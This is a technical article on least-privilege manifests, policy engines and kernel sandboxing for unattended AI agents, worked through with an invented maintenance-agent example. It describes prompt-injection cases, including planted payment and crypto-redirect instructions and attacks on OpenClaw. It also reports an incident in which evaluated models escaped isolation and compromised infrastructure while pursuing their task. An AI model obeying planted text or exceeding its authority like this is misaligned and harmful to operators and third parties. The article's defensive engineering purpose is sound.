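# Least-privilege manifests for autonomous AI agents: containment, scheduling, escalation and automated remediation

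## Why an unattended agent needs enforced limits

A least-privilege manifest is a machine-readable file that lists what an autonomous AI agent may read, write, reach over a network and run, and when. The agent does not control the file, and ordinary software enforces it. An agent here is a language model in a loop, together with the program, called the harness, that carries out what the model proposes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent is a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal.

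Some agents work under the supervision of a programmer who reads and approves each command before it runs, but others run unattended. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, can work with its owner's files, mail and online accounts. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) describes a timer that wakes OpenClaw every 30 minutes unless the owner changes the setting. There may be nobody present during such a run to refuse a bad action, so the limits that would stop one must be in place before the run starts.

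### One action, from text to effect

A maintenance agent for a web service will serve as a constructed example. The service runs as 20 identical copies, called replicas. The agent wakes every 15 minutes, reads the service's logs and metrics, and may ask to restart a replica. We assume for now that its owners have set no limits of their own and have given it a tool that runs any command.

When the timer fires, the harness assembles a text for the model: standing instructions, notes from earlier runs, descriptions of the available tools and the newest log lines. The model returns more text. If the logs show replica 14 timing out, the reply may contain a structured passage that names the command tool and gives, as its argument, the command that restarts replica 14. This has no effect on any machine until the harness parses the passage and starts a new process with that command. The operating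 system's kernel, which controls every process's access to files, devices and the network, checks whether the process may do what it is attempting. If it may, the replica restarts. The harness appends the command's output to the text and calls the model again, repeating the loop until the model signals that it has finished or the maximum number of steps is reached. Pirch and colleagues summarize OpenClaw-style agents in a sixteen-line algorithm that is much the same as this procedure.

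Only the harness and the kernel stood between the text and the restart. This harness runs whatever it can parse, and the kernel checks permissions by user account. On Unix-like systems, a process normally runs under the user account that started it, and so does every process it launches. If an administrator starts the harness from her own login, the kernel treats a command from the model exactly as it treats one she typed, and a command that deletes the service's database passes the same check as a restart. Hardy described this inheritance in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), writing that whoever invokes a program "yields his authority" to it. There is usually no further barrier inside the agent. Pirch and colleagues observe that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, the tools, the memory and the file access all operate in one trust domain.

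### Three ideas from older systems

Security engineers met this problem on the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and their vocabulary still fits. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines least privilege as giving every program and every user only the permissions that the job requires. For example, an airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the whole passenger list, so he can't release it by mistake or because a caller fools him. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that a program with few permissions can do little harm when it goes wrong. Their second reason was that fewer programs could have misused any given permission, which helps anyone who must investigate afterwards.

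Something must enforce a rule of this kind. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The report gives Honeywell's HIS 635 as an example of failure. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have left the problem of how to test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions completely.

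The confused deputy is a subtler fault, named in Hardy's "nearly true story" about the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not keep them apart when it opened a file. Tighter permissions would have helped only partly. Allowing the compiler to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing data, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for output. Hardy proposed passing the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that the compiler would write a user's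 output only where that user had the right to put it. An agent is in a similar position because its permissions come from its operator, but the file names, addresses and requests it acts on may come from anything it has read.

### Error, planted instructions and overreach

The Tymshare loss is also a documented case of the simplest kind of harm, destructive error. The program was an ordinary compiler, not an AI. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any mischief, but the billing data would have been lost either way. He says the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone added the permission to write in the directory. Language models can err in further ways, such as misreading a log or repeating a command after the situation has changed. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one wrong action could damage. For an agent running under an administrator's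 account, that is everything the administrator can reach.

Another source of harm is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. The harness gives the model instructions and data in a single text, and current models cannot reliably tell them apart. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, illustrate the attack with a travel agent that queries a compromised flight-search tool. The tool returns its results with a note telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment, and an undefended agent could pay. The maintenance agent is similarly exposed, because web logs routinely record text that visitors supply. A harness cannot simply strip out everything that reads like an instruction. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that tool documentation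 also has to change what an agent does, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker or a mistake, by pursuing its task beyond its authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under test in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) relayed OpenAI's explanation that the models had no malicious intent and acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". The incident shows that an agent can exceed its authority in this way, but because the evaluations ran with reduced safeguards, it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary deployment.

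Unlike treating these causes separately, limiting the agent's actions does not require identifying the cause. The maintenance agent cannot delete a database it cannot reach, whether it misreads a log, follows a planted sentence or draws up an overzealous repair plan.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what its limits are. OpenClaw does this with SOUL.md, a text file that has a section on boundaries. The harness inserts the file into the model's instructions at every call. Pirch and colleagues class such files as suggestions, because only the model interprets them and later text can override them.

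In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who heads the security vendor Pillar Security, argues that an agent that reconciles invoices may read records and propose corrections. It should need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details, even if it concludes that the change would resolve the discrepancy. He wants that limit set in the tools, credentials and access controls as well as in the prompt. Karliner has a commercial interest in this view, but the argument does not depend on his products.

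Training a model to refuse certain actions is more reliable than asking it to, but refusal is still only probable. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The maintenance agent runs 96 times a day. If a planted instruction stayed in its logs all day and the model independently resisted it with 99% probability in each run, the chance of at least one failure that day would be 1 − 0.99<sup>96</sup>, or about 62%. Real attackers do better, since they can search for wording that works. A model that polices itself does badly on Anderson's three requirements: the text it reads can alter its behaviour, nothing guarantees that it applies the rule on every action, and nobody can analyse it completely.

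Ge examined the March 2026 source code of OpenClaw, a widely used agent, and rated each of four layers of control as full, partial or none.

| Layer | What Ge requires | What OpenClaw had | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution sandbox | Isolation by the operating system | Docker containers, off by default | Partial |
| Intent verification | Hard-coded checks on tool calls | The text of SOUL.md | None |
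| Authorisation between agents | Minimum-privilege tokens | Nothing | None |
| Audit log | Append-only, unalterable records | A log directory that the agent can alter | Partial |

Ge proposed the four layers he used as his standard, and he read the code without attacking it. Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw, using recommended default settings where they could and counting an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. All 16 succeeded. OpenClaw still had no sandbox by default when they wrote, in May 2026. They also tested NemoClaw, which places an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Five of the same attacks failed there, including the theft of stored credentials and the rewriting of the agent's own configuration. The other 11 still worked, including unauthorised messages to outsiders. This comparison is about as direct as this literature offers,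 and in it the container stopped only the attacks its restrictions covered.

Newer models may resist more attacks, but an experiment by Pirch and colleagues gives little reason to make them the only barrier. When the researchers repeated their tests of another agent, IronClaw, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still succeeded, some after a change of wording. One failed on GPT-5.5 within the budget they allowed.

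### What enforcement cannot judge

A serious objection is that software outside the model can identify an action but not its purpose. A request to restart replica 14 looks the same whether the replica has hung or is the only healthy one left. Ge accepts that nobody can list in advance every action that a task in ordinary language authorises, so his intent layer uses a second language model, a judge, to compare each risky action with the original task. On his test set, the judges caught between 93% and 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from injected instructions or poisoned reference material. These rates are good, but the tests assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the judge. The rates also look weaker in practice, because if only one call in a hundred were malicious, over three quarters of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be legitimate.

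Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, needs only that page and its comment box, and a follow-up request changes what it needs. This is a real obstacle for a general assistant, and they treat it as an open research problem. It matters much less for the maintenance agent, whose task is the same on every run and whose owners can write down what it needs before the first one. Manifests are best suited to narrow, recurring work, which is also the work people are most inclined to leave unattended.

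The model's trained behaviour still matters a good deal within the limits. If the maintenance agent were allowed to restart one replica per run, it could choose badly every time and cause 96 needless restarts a day, nearly five for each replica, without breaking a rule. According to a news report, CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded in its July 2026 account that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend) as of security. That seems right, but enforced limits are still needed because training only makes bad actions rarer, and limits cap the harm from those that remain.

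### The parts that confine the maintenance agent

In its confined form, the invented agent loses its general command tool. It keeps its tool for reading logs and metrics and gains one for requesting a restart, and its harness runs under its own account with almost no permissions. When the model proposes restarting replica 14, the harness passes the request to a policy engine, code outside the model that checks each requested action against the manifest and allows or refuses it. An allowed request goes to a broker, a separate process that holds the restart credential and performs only a narrow set of checked actions. The agent never holds that credential. The broker must check that replica 14 is one of the 20, because a broker that restarted any machine the agent named would have Hardy's problem, as the Tymshare compiler did.

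Some faults need more than a restart. If replica 14 fails because its disk is full, the agent can escalate by handing the decision to an automated reviewer or a person, and either may refuse. An approval can take the form of a grant, a temporary, recorded addition to the agent's permissions with a stated scope and end. No grant can exceed the ceiling, the organisation's outer limit on what any of its agents may do. The request, the decision and the result are recorded in storage that the agent cannot alter.

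## What a manifest declares and how it decides a request

The policy engine can compare a request only with what the manifest lists, such as file paths, hosts, programs and tools. The published formats for OpenShell and Codex show what a manifest usually contains. OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment on the host machine. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which takes its limits from named permission profiles in a configuration file.

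### The fields

NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lists five main fields for OpenShell. An operator can change some of them while the agent works, but has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one to change the others.

| Field | What it sets | Changeable while running |
|---|---|---|
| `filesystem_policy` | Paths the agent may read, and paths it may also write | No |
| `landlock` | What to do if the kernel cannot enforce the file rules | No |
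| `process` | The user account the agent runs under | No |
| `network_policies` | Which programs may reach which hosts | Yes |
| `network_middlewares` | Extra checks or edits on outgoing web requests | Yes |

The agent cannot open any path that is missing from both file lists. OpenShell also checks the lists and rejects any path that contains `..`, which means "the folder above" and could lead out of an allowed folder. It also rejects an over-broad writable path such as `/`, the whole disk. The documented check for breadth covers only writable paths, so it would not stop an author from making the whole disk readable. OpenShell does not accept root, the administrator's account on Unix-like systems, as the agent's account. The default `landlock` setting is worth changing because, if the kernel lacks the feature that enforces the file rules, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent without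 them. The stricter setting prevents this.

A network rule specifies which programs may reach which hosts. In NVIDIA's example, the GitHub command-line program may reach GitHub's API, and the package manager npm may reach the npm registry, but neither may reach the other's host. For web traffic, a rule can also name the allowed methods and paths. The `read-only` preset permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which by convention only fetch information. If a service changes data in response to a GET request, the preset would still allow that request.

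A rule lets every program it lists reach every host it lists, so adding entries to a rule can grant access the operator didn't intend. If a rule lets program A reach host X, and an operator adds program B and host Y, the rule then allows four pairs, including A to Y and B to X. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, OpenShell rejects an incremental update of this kind unless the update lists every pair it would create.

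The manifest refers to credentials by name. The agent handles only a placeholder, which software outside the agent replaces with the real value when a request leaves. Permission to reach a host does not include permission to use a credential there. NVIDIA warns operators not to widen the network rules when OpenShell blocks a request because the credential belongs to another host.

The field references for OpenShell and Codex list no limits on processor time, memory or the length of a run, so the operator must set these limits in the container software or the operating system. Without them, an agent could obey every file and network rule and still use up the machine's memory or run indefinitely.

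### From a request to a decision

The documentation for Codex is precise enough to restate as a procedure. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, each path has the value `read`, `write` (which includes reading) or `deny` (which blocks both). A request for a file is decided in effect as follows:

1. Collect every entry whose path covers the requested file.
2. If there are none, refuse.
3. Otherwise, keep the most specific entry, which for plain folders is the deepest one.
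4. If several entries name the same path, `deny` beats `write`, and `write` beats `read`.
5. Allow the request if the surviving value includes the access it needs.

Refusing a request that matches no entry is called default deny. An author who forgets an entry then finds out quickly, because something the agent needs stops working. If unmatched requests were allowed instead, a forgotten entry would leave a file open and nobody would notice.

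A more specific entry overrides a broader one, so a manifest can deny access to a folder but allow access to part of it. OpenAI's example denies `~/Documents` and allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`. A request to write `~/Documents/codex/plan.md` matches both entries, and Codex allows it because the second is more specific. A request to read `~/Documents/tax.pdf` matches only the first entry, so Codex denies it.

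Codex treats network hosts differently from folders. For hosts, any matching denial overrides any matching permission, however specific the permission is. Denying `*.example.com` and allowing `api.example.com` therefore blocks `api.example.com`, whereas the same pattern applied to folders would allow access to the more specific folder.

A profile can also use `extends` to inherit a parent profile's entries, then add to or override them. OpenAI recommends starting from a built-in profile so that its protections carry over. One such protection keeps Codex's settings folder read-only inside a project that is otherwise writable. Codex does not allow a profile to extend the built-in profile that removes all restrictions, and rejects circular inheritance.

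An organisation, a user and a project may each supply a layer of settings. Let O, U and P be the sets of actions that each of them permits. If layers can only add permissions, the result is O ∪ U ∪ P, everything that at least one layer permits, so any layer can widen it. Codex's ordinary settings behave much like this. In OpenAI's example, the organisation's file adds one project folder to a profile, the user's file adds another, and the agent gets both. A layer with higher precedence can also replace an entry. The defaults an organisation writes into its ordinary settings are therefore not binding.

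Enforcing a ceiling requires an intersection. If C is the set of actions the organisation will ever tolerate, the effective permissions should be C ∩ (O ∪ U ∪ P), which removes everything outside C. Codex approximates this with a separate file of managed requirements, where administrators list the profiles that users may select. Codex refuses any profile missing from the list, including those added in future versions. In OpenShell, a global policy replaces the policy of every sandbox, and OpenShell rejects changes to individual sandboxes until an operator removes the global policy. This is simple to reason about, but it gives a log-reading agent and a code-writing agent the same permissions, which suits few organisations with more than one kind of agent.

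### The same rules with different answers

Each system's designers choose which rules take precedence, so people who move a manifest between systems may get unexpected results. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describes a sandbox in which a rule that denies writing always overrides one that allows it. The following rules look the same in both systems of each pair.

| Rules | Request | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
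| Deny `work`; allow writing in `work/reports` | Write `work/reports/may.txt` | Codex allows; srt refuses |
| Allow `**.example.com` | Connect to `example.com` | Codex allows; OpenShell refuses |

In the second row, the double asterisk covers the bare domain as well as its subdomains in Codex, but only the subdomains in OpenShell. An author who copies this rule from Codex to OpenShell loses the connection to the bare domain and will probably notice. Copying the rule from OpenShell to Codex opens the bare domain as an extra host, without causing a failure that would alert the author.

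Codex's approach to folders keeps manifests short, since the author can describe a broad area and then its exceptions. Making every denial final requires more entries, but a reviewer who finds a denial can rely on it without searching the rest of the file for something that overrides it. Final denials seem better for limits that must survive later edits by other people.

### A manifest for the maintenance agent

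The manifest below, its format and the agent it belongs to are all invented. The format uses Codex's precedence rules for files and OpenShell's matching rules for web addresses, and adds a timetable and resource limits.

```yaml
version: 1
schedule: every 15 minutes
process:
  user: "1500"
files:
  /srv/web/logs: read
  /srv/web/logs/payments: deny
  /srv/agent/notes: write
network:
  - program: /opt/agent/harness
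    host: models.example.com
    allow: ["POST /generate"]
  - program: /opt/agent/harness
    host: metrics.internal.example
    allow: ["GET /replicas/*"]
  - program: /opt/agent/harness
    host: broker.internal.example
    allow: ["POST /replicas/*/restart"]
credentials:
  models.example.com: model-key
  broker.internal.example: maintenance-login
limits:
  memory_mb: 512
  run_seconds: 300
```

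The names under `credentials` refer to secrets stored elsewhere. The broker login only identifies the agent to the broker, which keeps the restart credential to itself. Here are four requests from the harness:

| Request | Entries that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/srv/web/config/database.yml` | None | Refuse |
| Read `/srv/web/logs/payments/today.log` | `logs` (read) and `logs/payments` (deny) | Refuse; the deeper entry wins |
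| `POST /replicas/14/restart` to the broker | `POST /replicas/*/restart` | Allow |
| `POST /replicas/14/database/restart` to the broker | `POST /replicas/*/restart` | Allow |

The last decision is a mistake. The owners meant the asterisk to stand for a replica's number, but in OpenShell's web paths an asterisk matches any run of characters, including slashes. Here it matches `14/database`. If the broker has a command at that address that restarts the database behind a replica, the manifest allows the agent to run it.

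The owners could replace the asterisk with `[0-9]` in one rule and `[0-9][0-9]` in another, since each bracket matches a single digit. These patterns exclude the database but still match replica 99, which does not exist, so the manifest does not replace the broker's own check. The owners would be most likely to find the error by testing requests that should fail, because tests of permitted requests all pass with the asterisk.

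### Rules about a single tool call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside programs, called MCP servers. Manifests that control access to files and hosts cover these tools poorly. Codex's profiles govern only the commands it runs locally, and MCP servers have separate controls. OpenShell can allow or deny an MCP tool by name but cannot yet check the arguments passed to it. If the maintenance agent restarted replicas through an MCP tool, OpenShell could permit the tool but could not confine it to the 20 replicas.

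Checking arguments requires a richer language, such as Cedar, a policy language from AWS (Amazon's cloud business). Cedar rules permit or forbid a given user's action on a given resource under stated conditions. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) gives a rule for a customer-service agent that permits a call to the refund tool only if the caller carries the refund agent's tag and the amount is below 500. Every tool call must pass through a gateway outside the agent, which checks the rule, so nothing the model reads can change the limit. Brooker works on agent safety at AWS, which sells the gateway, but readers can easily check what the rule does by reading it.

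The same approach can also control individual system operations, a level below tools. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents a system for running scripts in a language that has no built-in access to the machine. A script can reach a file or service only through operations the system provides, and a Cedar policy must allow each call. AWS lists reading logs and restarting services among the jobs that need such a system, and these are almost exactly the maintenance agent's tasks.

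A rule of this kind applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of 499 would each satisfy Brooker's rule, and the company would lose 4,990. Brooker also imagines a policy of one refund per order, but the published rule does not express it. No condition on the amount could, because the decision depends on whether an earlier call has already refunded the order.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

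AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to fill this gap. It extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past tool calls and their results. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes four operators, which check whether an event happened within a given period, count how many times it happened, count the different values it involved and add up those values. When a request arrives, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates these operators against the recorded history, and Cedar uses the results like any other fact about the request.

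In an example from AWS's documentation, *Temporal policies*, a rule permits a share sale only if the same number of shares in the same stock was approved for sale within the past hour. An approval for 100 shares therefore does not authorise the sale of 1,000. As in Cedar, a request fails unless some rule permits it, and a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`.

Strands Box, another AWS release, brings Dogwood to agents on a personal computer. It is a developer preview that so far runs only on Macs with Apple's own processors. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* reports that the agent's actions pass through four checkpoints, for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic. All four write to a single history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script.

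This rule is a strong defence against planted instructions, because an agent that has read private data can no longer send it out. But the maintenance agent's harness sends a request to the model's host at every step, so a ban on all outgoing requests would end the run as soon as the agent read a customer record. The owners would have to exempt the model's host, and probably the broker. Strands Box also lets an owner grant the agent direct access to a folder, and the history doesn't record reads from that folder. If the customer folder is one of these, the rule never takes effect.

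A rule can also fail in a subtler way if it counts actions at the wrong time. InfoQ relays AWS's example of an agent that may transfer at most $5,000 and issues three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then blocks the third transfer, which would bring the total to $6,000. Rules that require approval should check for the completed response, because a request alone doesn't show that approval was given.

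A more important trap for an agent that wakes on a timer is that its history can reset at each wake-up. In AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for running agents, Dogwood's history belongs to a session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Suppose the maintenance agent's owners allow three restarts per hour, and the harness starts a new session at each wake-up. The count resets four times an hour, so the agent could restart 12 replicas in an hour without breaking the rule. A ban on outgoing requests after the agent reads a customer record can fail the same way, because the new session has no record of that read while the agent's notes may still contain the customer's data. Reusing one identifier across runs would help, as long as something other than the agent chooses it. Even then, any change to the history-based rules ends the open sessions and clears their histories.

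Rules with memory are also harder to analyse and to enforce reliably. Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, and AWS has tools that can analyse a set of Cedar policies mathematically. InfoQ reports that those tools do not work on Dogwood's history conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The publicly released interpreter is for experiments only, and anyone building on it must supply a trustworthy record of events. Strands Box adds two interpreters and several protocol handlers to the code that must be correct. Brooker acknowledges that bugs in this code "could mean bypassed policy". Anderson was worried about the same risk in 1972 when he required that an enforcement mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

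For the maintenance agent, it is sensible to put every rule that can be decided from a single request in the plain manifest, and to use the request history only for the few limits that need it, such as a cap on restarts. If the manifest denies all access to the payments folder, there is no need for a rule about what the agent may do after reading a payments log.

### AgentBound: permissions for tool servers

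*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete published test of a manifest format for agents. It addresses MCP servers, which usually run with all the permissions of the user who started them. Its system, AgentBound, borrows from Android, where an app must declare which parts of the phone it uses.

An AgentBound manifest describes a server's purpose in a sentence or two and lists permissions from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, deleting files, running commands, making network connections or using the camera. These permissions are general, so when the server runs, the user must narrow each one to a particular folder or web address and consent to it. If the server needs something outside its manifest, AgentBound stops it. A container enforces the permissions, and the server's code needs no changes.

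To see what real servers require, Bühler and colleagues took the 300 most popular servers from a public directory of about 6,000, and could download and use 296. A language model drafted five manifests for each server from its code and documentation, and a larger model merged them. Of the 296 final manifests, 83.1% listed outgoing network access, 79.6% environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and keys) and 74.1% reading files. Because each of these permissions appears in most manifests, the general list distinguishes servers very little, and most of the protection has to come from narrowing the permissions to particular folders and addresses.

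The security tests support this. A server that the researchers built to steal a login key succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked its network access, the server could read the key but not send it. When AgentBound also restricted its file access, the server could not read the key. AgentBound also stopped two published malicious servers that redirected traffic to an attacker's address. It did not stop one that claimed to tell the time. That server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer made with another server's tool to a different address. The transfer used a permitted tool and connection, and only the destination address, an argument to the tool, was wrong. A database injection attack (commands hidden in the data sent to a database) also got through.

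AgentBound adds little delay. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. It also added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to each server start, so an agent that started one server 96 times a day would lose well under a minute a day to slower starts.

### Generated manifests and hand-written ones

Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' developers and asked whether they were correct and complete. Their summary gives an accuracy of 80.9%, but most developers never answered. The paper reports the outcomes as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

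| Outcome | Manifests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted as correct | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |

The 80.9% appears to be 17 out of the 21 that received a verdict. With so few verdicts, a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 60% to 92%. It also assumes that the developers who answered resemble those who did not, which there is little reason to believe. Glancing at a plausible list and replying "It's accurate, thanks" takes less work than finding a fault, and the 71 projects that did not reply may include many that nobody maintains.

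The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. The generated manifest matched the hand-written one exactly for 28 servers (58%), and most of the others differed by one permission. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 individual permissions (96.5%), but this figure is less useful because the typical server needs only about three of the 17 permissions compared, so an empty manifest would have agreed on roughly 80% of them.

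The comparison also casts doubt on the developers' verdicts. No developer reported a missing permission, so the paper concludes that the generator missed none. But 23 of the 29 disagreements with the hand-written manifests were permissions that the generator had left out. Either the developers overlooked omissions or the researchers listed permissions that the servers did not need. Readers cannot tell which from the study, because only one researcher wrote each reference manifest.

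When a manifest omits a permission the server needs, the server fails at some task and its owner finds out, but an unnecessary permission causes no failure and can stay in place for years until an attacker finds a use for it. Encouragingly, only six of the 29 disagreements were about unnecessary permissions. One developer rejected a manifest because it included permission to read files, which the server never did. Another objected that access to environment variables should cover only the ones the server uses. AgentBound leaves that narrowing to the consent step, when a hurried user may approve whatever appears.

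A deeper limitation of generated manifests is that the generator infers what a server needs from what its code does. If the code steals keys, reading the key file looks like a need. The study did not test this. For the published malicious servers, the researchers used manifests generated from the original, harmless versions, and they wrote or checked the other manifests by hand. The results therefore show that a good manifest contains a malicious server, but not that a generator would produce a good manifest from malicious code. An attacker could also plant instructions in the code for the generator to read.

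The main argument for generating manifests is that it saves time and money. Generating two sets of 296 manifests cost $99.25, or about 17 cents each, while each researcher spent eight hours on 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. For someone installing dozens of other people's servers, a generated draft that a person then prunes is much better than no manifest. The maintenance agent needs only one manifest, and its owners know what the job requires without reading any code, so spending twenty minutes writing it is reasonable. They could still ask a model to look for entries that are broader than the job requires, such as the asterisk that let the agent restart a database.

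## Isolating the agent's process from those that hold privileges

The maintenance agent's manifest denies access to the payments logs, but it is a text file and cannot enforce that rule. The kernel can enforce it on every program the harness starts. However, the kernel can only withhold permissions, and the agent's job depends on restarting a replica, which the agent should not have permission to do itself. The agent's owners therefore give that permission to the broker.

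### What the kernel can refuse

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends that the operating system enforce the agent's limits, because it covers every process in the sandbox however that process started. Having the harness inspect each command before running it is not enough, since the harness cannot see or control what a program does once it has started. For example, forbidding a download tool achieves little if the agent may run Python, because a Python script can download files too.

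Most sandboxes combine several of the mechanisms below. Child processes inherit all of them, with one exception for user accounts.

| Mechanism | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Other accounts' private files and processes | Files that every account may read; the network |
| No-new-privileges flag | Gaining permissions by starting another program | Permissions the process already has |
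| Namespaces, which containers use | Folders, processes and networks outside a private view | Whatever is inside the view; bugs in the shared kernel |
| Landlock (Linux) | Files outside a list of paths | Files that were already open |
| System-call filter (seccomp, on Linux) | Chosen kinds of request to the kernel | Misuse of the requests it allows |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | File and network operations outside a profile | Whatever the profile allows |
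| Virtual machine | Direct use of the host's kernel and files | Shared folders, networks and credentials inside the machine |

A few programs, such as `sudo`, start with the administrator's permissions no matter who launches them. A bug or an overly permissive setting in one of them could give the agent those permissions. Setting the no-new-privileges flag on the agent's process prevents this, and neither the process nor its children can clear the flag. However, the flag does not stop a privileged service that is already running from carrying out the agent's requests.

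The choice of account also matters, because the kernel identifies accounts by number. On Debian Linux, for example, number 33 is the web server's account, so an agent running as user 33 could change any file within its reach that the web server may change. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns of such collisions and recommends a dedicated account.

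Landlock lets an ordinary process give up access to files without an administrator's help, and the process cannot get that access back. In early versions, a process barred from writing to a file could still empty it, so OpenShell requires the version of Landlock that arrived with Linux 6.2.

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file or make a network connection. OpenShell's filter blocks calls that mount file systems, read another process's memory or load code into the kernel, none of which the maintenance agent needs. This kind of filter can't protect the payments logs, because it can detect a request to open a file but can't read the file's name.

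Inside a user namespace, a process can appear to be the administrator while the host still treats it as an ordinary user, so it has few permissions on the host if it breaks out of its container. But creating a user namespace also lets an ordinary process use parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators, where it may find bugs, so some Linux distributions restrict the practice. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's fallback helper on Linux needs these namespaces, and gives a command that lifts the restriction. The command applies to the whole machine, which is a real drawback on a server that runs other software. OpenShell's filter at least prevents the confined agent from creating user namespaces of its own.

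These mechanisms can't all be ranked on a single scale of strength. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it protects against kernel bugs better than a container does. But an agent in a virtual machine with open internet access can send out customer data, which an ordinary process with no network access cannot do. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed that capable models can defeat weak isolation, and the Red Team recommends a separate kernel where possible.

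### Starting the agent inside its limits

Designers also have to decide which processes to sandbox. Octopus Deploy's *Claude Agent Step security and compliance* describes two options for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The built-in sandbox confines shell commands and the processes they start, but the agent's internal tools and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. A separate program, Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, can sandbox the whole agent instead.

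Wrapping the whole agent suits the maintenance agent, because it has no command tool and all its reading happens in the harness. A sandbox around shell commands would confine nothing. Its launch could run as follows. The example is constructed, and the order follows OpenShell's:

1. A launcher with administrator's permissions creates a container that holds the harness, the web logs and the agent's notes. It covers the payments folder with an empty one.
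2. The launcher gives the container no network connection, only a socket to a proxy outside.
3. It switches to user 1500, gives up every administrator's power and sets the no-new-privileges flag.
4. It applies the manifest's file rules through Landlock.
5. It installs the system-call filter and starts the harness.

The empty folder is necessary because Landlock cannot express every rule in the manifest. Allowing a folder also allows everything beneath it, so Landlock cannot permit `/srv/web/logs` while refusing `/srv/web/logs/payments`. Whoever translates a manifest into kernel rules has to look for such mismatches. The filter is applied last because it blocks some calls that the earlier steps use.

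The socket makes the network rules hard to bypass. OpenShell can disable networking in the container and pass each connection request to a supervisor outside, which applies the manifest. A program that ignores its proxy settings then has no other route to the network. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell relies instead on the cluster's own network rules, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that their networking software enforces them.

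Allowed hosts still need scrutiny. Docker, whose sandbox filters traffic by domain, warns that allowing `github.com` gives an agent access to everything on it, including pages where the agent could post stolen data. GitLab notes that an agent that takes over an allowed service can use that service's own connections. The maintenance agent's owners therefore have to treat the metrics server and the broker as part of the boundary and keep both up to date.

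### The compromises in Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the reasons for the coding agent's default limits. Commands may write in the project folder where Codex is working, except in a few protected configuration folders, and they have no network access. They may read almost any file that the user can read, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the machine.

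OpenAI acknowledges that broad read access can expose files containing API keys. The ban on networking removes much of this danger because a command cannot upload a key without a connection. But if the user allows network access so that Codex can download a library, the agent can read the keys and may be able to send them out.

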